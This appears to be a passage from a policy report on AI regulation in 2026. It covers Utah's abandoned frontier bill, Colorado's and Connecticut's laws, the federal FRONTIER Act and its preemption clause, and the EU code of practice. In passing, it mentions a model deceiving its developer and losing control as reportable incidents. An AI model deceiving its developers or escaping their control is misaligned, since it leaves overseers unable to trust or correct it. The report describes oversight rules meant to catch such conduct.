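A House committee recommended the bill on January 27 by 8 votes to none, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 5 the full House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for setting it aside, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later, in the one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the White House told the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that goes against its AI agenda.

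The House never voted on HB 286. BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the House bills that had not passed when the session ended on March 6. Another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438 on companion chatbots, passed the House 68 to 1 and fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) incorrectly reports that HB 286 died in the Senate.

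The legislative record shows that the House set the bill aside before the letter, which complicates the usual account that the letter stopped a bill on its way to passing. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reverses the order, placing the letter a few days before the House acted. White House officials had, however, contacted Fiefia before the letter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that they had spent the previous two weeks urging him to drop the bill, so the first of those conversations may have come before February 5. A source said they had told him no change would satisfy them. At the least, the letter made it much harder to bring the bill back to the floor.

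### Why Utah's leaders gave way

The White House published no reasons for opposing the bill. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said officials had raised national security concerns, but that he did not explain them when asked. Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters he understood the administration's worry about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill gave little basis for that worry, since it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, let developers redact documents to protect national security, and allowed the state to accept equivalent federal reporting rules.

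Schultz and Cullimore also had their own objections. Schultz told the Deseret News (2026) that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids", and Cullimore said it departed from Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Cullimore had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, so his objection may well have been sincere. Fiefia answered that he was asking companies only to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents.

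In a January poll that the Deseret News obtained, more than nine in ten voters backed each part of the bill.

Only one legislator made the argument that a race to the bottom depends on, that a state loses AI business by regulating. Senator Daniel McCay told the AP that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" (AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026)). He said this after the bill had died, while running against Fiefia in a primary election, and the bill had never reached the Senate. His prediction also doesn't fit the bill. As with SB 1047, a large developer would have gained nothing by moving its offices, and the main duties didn't apply to local startups. According to Cabrera, other Republican leaders worried that companies would move to countries with laxer laws, not to other states.

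Federal pressure explains more. In Florida, an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis passed the Senate, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The AP reports that the administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Republican-controlled Louisiana and Missouri. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws threatened every state with lawsuits and lost funding, yet the Democratic governors of New York and Illinois went on to sign frontier AI laws. The White House seems to have had more influence over Republican legislators than its formal threats gave it elsewhere. This pattern is based on a handful of states, and local objections like Cullimore's probably contributed in some of them.

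David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had justified the campaign as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. According to Model Republic, he had even praised Governor Hochul for moving New York's bill closer to SB 53. Fiefia's bill was also close to SB 53, and if the patchwork had been the main concern, officials could have asked him to remove the parts that differed. They offered him no such option, which suggests that they did not want a third state to adopt California's template at all.

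### The sponsor moves to the Senate

On June 23, Fiefia beat McCay in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he is now a senator-elect. He had made AI regulation central to his campaign, so defying the White House evidently did not stop him from winning, though one primary can't show how many people voted for him because of it.

He has not promised to reintroduce HB 286. After the primary, he said the chamber might change "but the issues and my focus won't" (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Earlier, he told KSL he would work with industry between sessions to refine the approach. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still treated a 2027 frontier bill as an open question.

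Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, might support a new bill. He defended state regulation within days of the White House letter. In September he asked Congress to require reports of serious safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluation of AI systems, according to FOX 13's *Goc. Cox calls on AI framework*. He wanted these rules to be a national minimum that states could exceed. HB 286 contained the first two, but independent evaluation would go further than the bill did.

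### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning software used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than frontier models. The EU's AI Act has a similar category. Companies had to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of traits such as race or sex.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 but voiced concerns and asked for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026). Legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department also challenged it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phillip Weiser had confirmed that he would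 not enforce the old act that summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler).

Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on May 14. The 2024 act therefore never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. Colorado dropped three of its main duties:

- the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026));
- mandatory risk management programs (Holland & Knight (2026));
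- yearly impact assessments.

Colorado's SB 189, the narrower replacement for its AI Act, applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. Companies must then meet transparency and documentation requirements, and consumers get certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the old act, a company using hiring software would have had to assess its effects every year. Under the new one, it mainly has to tell people about the software and keep records. SB 189 does add one protection by voiding contract clauses in which a company makes someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of these tools. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

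Utah abandoned a bill, whereas Colorado weakened a statute it had already enacted, a clear case of dilution. There is still little sign of competition between states. Polis asked for changes in 2024, when Joe Biden was president and no federal order against state AI laws existed, so the Trump administration did not start the effort to weaken the act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act ever since he signed it, and that the replacement had broad bipartisan support. Lowenstein Sandler mentions heavy criticism from industry, but a company that wants to hire or lend in Colorado can't avoid the law by moving its headquarters.

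Federal pressure probably affected the timing. Colorado's act was the only state law that Trump's order named. By late April the state faced a court order against the act, which Governor Polis had doubted from the start, and he signed the replacement 17 days later. Defending the old act would have meant putting money and political effort into a law that few of the state's leaders still wanted in that form. Opposition within the state, much of it from business, seems the best explanation for the repeal, and the lawsuits seem the best explanation for why it came in May instead of after another delay.

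### Connecticut protects whistleblowers only

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5 in late May 2026, although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. Law firms date the signing to May 27 or May 29. Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026) reports that his office announced on May 29 that he had signed it earlier. The act has 39 sections on subjects from companion chatbots to layoff notices, and its duties begin between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

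The frontier provisions are a small part of the Connecticut legislation. They use the same thresholds as California and New York and cover developers that do business in Connecticut. They protect employees but, as Morrison Foerster (2026) points out, don't require a safety framework. A frontier developer can't punish an employee who works on catastrophic risks for reporting that the public faces a specific and substantial danger, and it must tell its employees about their rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). By January 1, 2027, large developers must also set up an internal process for reporting concerns (LexBlog).

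The public loses little for now from Connecticut's omission of a framework requirement, since California already requires the same companies to publish one. But Connecticut's attorney general has no such requirement to enforce. The whistleblower rules add more, because one state's employee protections, unlike a published document, don't automatically extend to other states.

The rules on hiring software in Connecticut's SB 5 resemble Colorado's new approach. From October 2027, employers must tell workers and applicants about the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act requires no risk assessments for these tools and doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination. Both states settled on notice within the same month, though Colorado did so by cutting back an existing law. California had similarly scaled back its approach between SB 1047 and SB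 53.

Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill despite federal pressure, and CCIA's request also failed. Lobbying may have narrowed the bill earlier, during Connecticut's several years of debate over AI regulation, but there is also a simpler explanation for the small frontier section, which is that legislators could leave the rest to California and New York.

Connecticut does show some interest in attracting AI companies. SB 5 includes planning for a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies can test products under state supervision with some rules relaxed. Utah already runs one, the Learning Lab, alongside a $100 million program to give local businesses access to computing power. A state might plausibly win the small firms these programs are meant for, unlike the few large developers that the frontier bills covered. If states do compete for AI businesses, they are more likely to do it through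 sandboxes and subsidies than through frontier laws.

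## Washington: attempts to override state laws, and a federal bill built on them

The White House letter against Utah's bill had no legal force, and neither does most of what Washington has done about state AI laws since 2025. The Constitution, a valid act of Congress or a rule made under one can override a state law, but Congress has passed no act that overrides state AI laws. Members of both parties in the House have written a bill that would, and most of the duties it would impose come from the state laws it would override.

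### Attempts without a statute

A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws came closest to overriding them. Republicans put it into a budget bill that the Senate could pass with a simple majority. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If it had stayed in the bill, it would have become federal law.

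President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, states whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to money for purposes other than building networks under BEAD, the federal broadband expansion program.

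An executive order binds federal agencies but not states. The task force can sue, but only a judge can strike down a state's law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that December that the president can't "eliminate" state laws or ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Still, a lawsuit can lead a state to change its law without a final ruling, and Colorado replaced its AI act before any court had decided whether the challenges to it were sound.

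On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework itself does not change anyone's legal duties.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts find implied preemption when a federal law doesn't mention state laws but a particular state law interferes with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement tells the public how an agency reads the law, and courts are free to read it differently. Colorado had also repealed the 2024 act, the commission's main example, seven weeks before the vote. The theory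 fits frontier laws poorly because no federal statute yet covers the same duties, so SB 53 and its successors have little to conflict with.

### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It came days after Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors invited comments but had not introduced the draft as a bill, so Congress could not yet vote on it. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that a policy for such a powerful technology would last only if both parties wrote it.

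The draft combined duties on frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws about AI development. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not have overridden laws such as Illinois's, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says it would have preempted state rules for three years.

State legislators saw the preemption clause as a freeze. On June 16, 203 of them from 42 states asked Congress to remove it. The signers included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). State-level opposition to federal preemption is therefore bipartisan, although Republican legislators in Utah and Florida had given way to the White House earlier in the year.

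### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats also sponsored it. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

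| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; yearly outside audit; public registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
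| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The bill's large tier covers some companies that the state laws leave out. A developer that spent $2 billion over three years and earned $100 million would have the heavier federal duties, though its revenue would be far below the state threshold of $500 million a year. A laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would still avoid those duties. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the scheme, and this official could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

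The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than any state law's. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if no one is hurt. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke bad behavior applies only to a model that deceives its developer, not to loss of control. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, whereas it could have disputed almost every part of California's definition. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft allowed 15 days for reporting.

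The framework covers much the same topics as the state versions, but the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for it within 180 days of enactment. Under the state laws, a company largely decides how demanding its own plan is.

The federal bill takes its yearly audit requirement from Illinois law, in places word for word, including the rules on the auditor's independence and on what the auditor may copy. The audits would begin a year after enactment.

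The bill also contains the review that Scott Wisor of Secure AI found missing in Illinois. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge both whether their safeguards are adequate and whether they follow them. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge consistently because it weighs ordinary commercial and scientific gains against a small chance of mass death, and because each verifier would propose its own methods for the Under Secretary to approve. TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective determinations" was only partly fair to the Illinois audit, but it applies fully here.

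The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to be candid. A verifier loses its license if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But developers choose their own verifiers, and the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

A bad assessment would carry no penalty of its own. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on that response. But a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Violating an order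 could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

No American state has such a power, although California's agencies have proposed one. Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk by any other means.

The June draft protected whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention them.

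### What Section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A separate clause preserves generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, laws that protect minors, and states' own purchasing rules.

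The bill never defines "new". If the word refers to time, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would survive and only later additions would be void. If it refers to content, a state could repeat the federal duties but not add to them. The verb "enforce" suggests that the clause covers existing laws. So does the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, which describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three laws. A court would give a sponsor's summary less weight than the text, so developers and attorneys general would probably spend years litigating what "new" means.

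If the clause does cover existing state laws, it would override them before the federal requirements that replace them take effect. Section 9 does not delay the clause, but developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Had the bill become law on January 1, 2027, no one could have required a frontier framework in the United States until January 2028. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in place until the federal versions are ready.

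The clause also covers some companies that would have no federal duties. It defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, and its incident-reporting part applies to any AI model. A state might therefore be unable to require a company with a small medical model to report the theft of the model's weights, even though the federal bill would impose no duties on that company.

However, Section 9(b) would not block the strictest rules that states have considered, because it covers only disclosures, audits and incident reports. In November, California's agencies proposed requiring incident reports within 48 hours and model testing by licensed auditors, and the clause would block both. It would not block the same agencies' proposal to let state officials order a shutdown, or a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which was the central feature of SB 1047. Developers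 could still argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal one, but Section 9(b) would not support that argument. Whistleblower protections in California, Illinois and Connecticut should also survive because they are outside the clause's scope.

The bill's preemption clause has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored Utah's failed bill, criticized the federal bill at a Washington panel on December 1, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Only the June draft had a three-year limit, but his objection is stronger against a clause that never expires.

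### Trahan's change to a floor

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a section-by-section outline of a revised bill that switches to "floor preemption," which leaves stricter state laws in place. She had not released the bill's text by the end of the month.

The federal bill will have to say how to compare two laws. California allows 15 days for an incident report and the federal bill allows 72 hours, so the federal deadline is stricter. Penalties are harder to compare. New York can fine a developer $3 million for a repeat violation, while the federal bill caps fines at $1 million but treats each day as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $30 million. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, a state law with one stricter clause might be preempted because the rest of it was weaker. Comparing them clause by clause would preserve more of the state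 laws, but developers would have to track which clauses still applied.

### The Illinois audit under each federal rule

Illinois's yearly audit, which begins in 2028, shows how much depends on the form of preemption.

| Federal rule | The Illinois audit | A federal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, from July 2025 | Unenforceable until July 2035 | None |
| Section 9(b), if it covers existing laws | Unenforceable for as long as the act lasts | Every year, starting a year after enactment |
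| Section 9(b), if it covers only later laws | Stays, but Illinois can't extend it | Every year, alongside the state's |
| Federal floor | Stays wherever it is more protective | Every year, alongside the state's |

The moratorium would have left audits optional for seven and a half years, because no state could have required them. Some developers might have hired auditors anyway, as the White House accord calls for.

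Under the stricter reading of Section 9(b), the federal bill would replace Illinois's law with a similar one that has a narrower audit. The federal auditor would check only whether a company followed its framework, while the Illinois auditor also checks the company's transparency reports, its summaries of internal risks and its public statements. If a developer followed its framework but misstated a test result in a transparency report, only the Illinois auditor would be expected to look at that report.

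State attorneys general, including Illinois's, could opt in to receive incident reports and redacted audits, and could sue under the federal act. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over a violation, states could not bring their own cases over it, and any state case already under way would stop. An administration that preferred light enforcement could therefore take over a state's case and settle it cheaply.

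If the federal bill set only a minimum standard, Illinois would probably keep the wider scope of its audit. A developer would then need two audits with nearly identical instructions, and one auditor could presumably do both. The extra cost would be small for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

### The industry's case for one rule

The sponsors defended the July bill as a single standard to replace a patchwork of state laws. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Companies have wanted such a standard for some time, and OpenAI has published a blueprint for one.

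Trevor Wagener, chief economist at CCIA, the trade group that opposed New York's June bill, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, and that figure is CCIA's own assumption. If the effect were half as large and revenue fell in proportion, the total would be about $320 billion. If state laws barely slowed adoption, less than $40 billion would remain. The estimate also covers all state AI laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and nearly all of them did not deal with frontier safety. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system is unlikely to be put off because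 the developer had to publish a safety framework. Since the FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties itself, Section 9(b) would save only the extra cost of complying with several similar laws instead of one.

CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument on the December panel. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information they would need to do it. Such conflicts are a problem for a national company, and Congress is the obvious body to solve them. But the state frontier laws don't conflict in this way, so his argument supports federal rules for age checks more than it supports Section 9(b). Schruers also worried about costs for small businesses, but the heaviest frontier duties don't apply to them.

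He said the objective was a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." A federal floor would set a common minimum for companies, but states could still add duties, so it would meet only part of his demand.

### The case against a ceiling

In their June letter, state legislators argued that a freeze would leave them unable to respond while AI advanced quickly. They also warned that the tech industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" against laws it was not meant for, according to Broadband Breakfast. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return".

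The July bill addressed much of this. It expressly protects state laws on all three subjects, as long as they don't impose duties on developers over how they build or release models. In return, its audit and emergency powers go further than any state's. States would still lose flexibility in the three areas that Section 9(b) covers.

That loss would matter because the states have been revising their rules quickly. In the two months after the Hugging Face attack, California passed its laws on auditors and its governor ordered agencies to propose tougher rules. Congress has passed nothing comparable in the year and a half since the moratorium vote. If an incident exposed a gap in the federal definitions, the Under Secretary could adjust some details by regulation, but only Congress could add a new duty.

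On the panel, Fiefia said states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division is close to the argument for federal rules that Revesz accepted, and it would make most of what Section 9(b) covers a federal responsibility. Fiefia also said he plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill in Utah's next session because Congress hasn't acted. The two positions are consistent if states should step aside only once a federal law exists.

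Butler said Congress should match the strongest state protections. He argued that ordinary preemption could then resolve the direct conflicts, making an express bar on state laws unnecessary. The FRONTIER Act already comes close to matching the strongest protections in the state frontier laws.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, it will expire and have to be introduced again.

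Obernolte has said that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI bill before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper's description, which includes a federal standards center with $100 million a year, fits the June draft better than the FRONTIER Act, so it is unclear which text he meant.

Politico reported that he had yet to accept Trahan's revisions and that she might go ahead without him, as Lau and colleagues note. Her version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that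 he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling. But in December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard".

The election has therefore made a ceiling unlikely to pass the next House, but a floor is still not likely to become law. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump has little reason to sign a floor, because it would add federal duties while leaving stricter state laws alone, the opposite of what his March framework sought. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if everyone voted. On the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also gives a cautious outlook on the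 scope and timing of any law under divided government.

The states may respond first. If Roe's account of Delaware applies to AI, New York settled for California's text partly out of fear of what Congress might do, and that fear should now be weaker. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, six more than before. If states pass stricter laws in 2027, that would suggest the threat of a federal ceiling had been holding them back.

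### A copy and a cap

The FRONTIER Act is stronger evidence that rules spread than any single state law. It takes its 72-hour deadline from New York, its audit from Illinois, and its framework and transparency reports from the text that California passed first. Federal regulators adopted California's car standards in the same way. Developers would owe these duties nationwide, and Utah's attorney general could enforce them even though Utah has no frontier law of its own.

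For the three states with their own laws, the same bill would be a ceiling. It is stricter than California's law on nearly every point except whistleblowers, so it would not lower protection on the day it took effect. But it would stop California from going ahead with 48-hour reports and Illinois from having its auditors test models, and a standard that was strict in 2026 could look lax by 2030. The car standards avoided this because Congress let California keep setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

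A federal law can raise the rules in 47 states and also prevent all 50 from raising them further. Trahan's proposed federal minimum would still raise the rules in those 47 states but let any state go further. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to it.

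## The European Union: the code of practice and the delayed duties

The European Union adopted duties for frontier developers in 2024, more than a year before California did. In 2026 it postponed a large part of its AI Act, after complaints from European industry and pressure from Washington. The postponement did not affect the frontier duties, but the Union had already softened them while independent experts were turning the act into practical instructions for companies.

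### What the act requires of the largest models

The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer could not escape it by moving its offices, and the same is true of the American laws.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this category, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

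The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations would put many more models in the top tier than the American threshold of 10^26. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The duties below come from the European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

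| Duty | Which models | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation | All general-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
| Information on capabilities and limits | Same as above | Companies that build products on the model |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | All | No one automatically |
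| Summary of the training content | All | The public |
| Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Systemic risk | The AI Office |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Systemic risk | The AI Office |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Protection of the model and its equipment against cyberattacks | Systemic risk | The AI Office |

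The training summary is the only document the act makes every developer publish, and it helps copyright holders more than people worried about a catastrophe. The rest goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite. It makes large developers publish their frameworks and gives the state little else except incident reports and summaries of internal risks.

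### How the code turns the duties into documents

The act doesn't say how to evaluate a model or what a risk assessment must contain. It leaves that to a code of practice written by 13 independent experts. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, ten weeks late, according to *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

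Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the steps the developer will take when a model reaches each one, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each new model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them, adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Every signatory has to consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer records the results in a model report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market.

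The code requires signatories to publish much less. They must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. The code therefore guarantees the public less information than SB 53 does, although the AI Office may know far more about a model than California's attorney general does.

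The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report serious damage to people's health or rights, to property or to the environment.

The European rules cover more events than the American laws do, but their deadlines are not always shorter. They give a developer ten days to report a death, while New York's 72-hour deadline applies to every critical safety incident.

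### What the drafters gave up

The Union has always been less strict on frontier models than its reputation suggests. National governments were reluctant to impose any duties on frontier developers during the AI Act negotiations, according to CSIS, and legislators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for cloud companies. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found California's SB 1047 too burdensome.

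The code's drafters then softened its requirement for external evaluation. The act lets developers evaluate their own models, and companies objected that a code explaining how to comply with the act shouldn't add a duty to hire outsiders. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code kept the duty but added the two exceptions, for models similar to one already considered safe and for developers that can't find qualified evaluators.

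The companies' legal argument had merit, but the exceptions could cover many releases. A developer that improves its model every few months may be able to argue each time that the new version is as safe as the last one, even if the tenth version is very different from the first. The second exception depends on whether enough evaluators are available, which is also uncertain in Illinois.

Two other changes drew less attention. The third draft, from March 2025, contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The final code mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a "healthy risk culture". European workers lose little because, as CSIS notes, the Union's whistleblowing directive already protects them well. The early drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it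 to a list of risks to consider. The industry's complaint that the code went beyond the act may have influenced these changes too, though the link is clearest for external evaluation.

The code was weakened before adoption, as in New York, but it is still stricter than SB 53 on outside checks, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### Who signed the code

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying it restricts innovation. No Chinese company signed.

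A developer that doesn't follow the code is still bound by the act and has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The incentives favor signing, but Meta's decision shows that a large American company could still refuse to sign.

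xAI's partial signature is also informative. It accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and objected to the others, which include the copyright rules. For at least one frontier developer, the safety duties were evidently easier to accept than the rules on training data.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. It delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would otherwise have started six days later. These duties apply to AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, and in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review lists the new dates.

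| Part of the act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Duties for models already on the market by August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | No change |
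| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change Article 53, which contains the basic duties for general-purpose models. In the official text of the amended act, the European Commission marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and none is in that article. Enforcement of the basic duties, and of the additional ones for models with systemic risk, began on schedule.

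The Omnibus therefore postponed the Union's rules on uses of AI by 12 to 16 months but did not weaken its frontier disclosure rules. The European Commission said consultations in 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges", and the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were indeed not ready. Colorado had gone further two months earlier by repealing similar rules.

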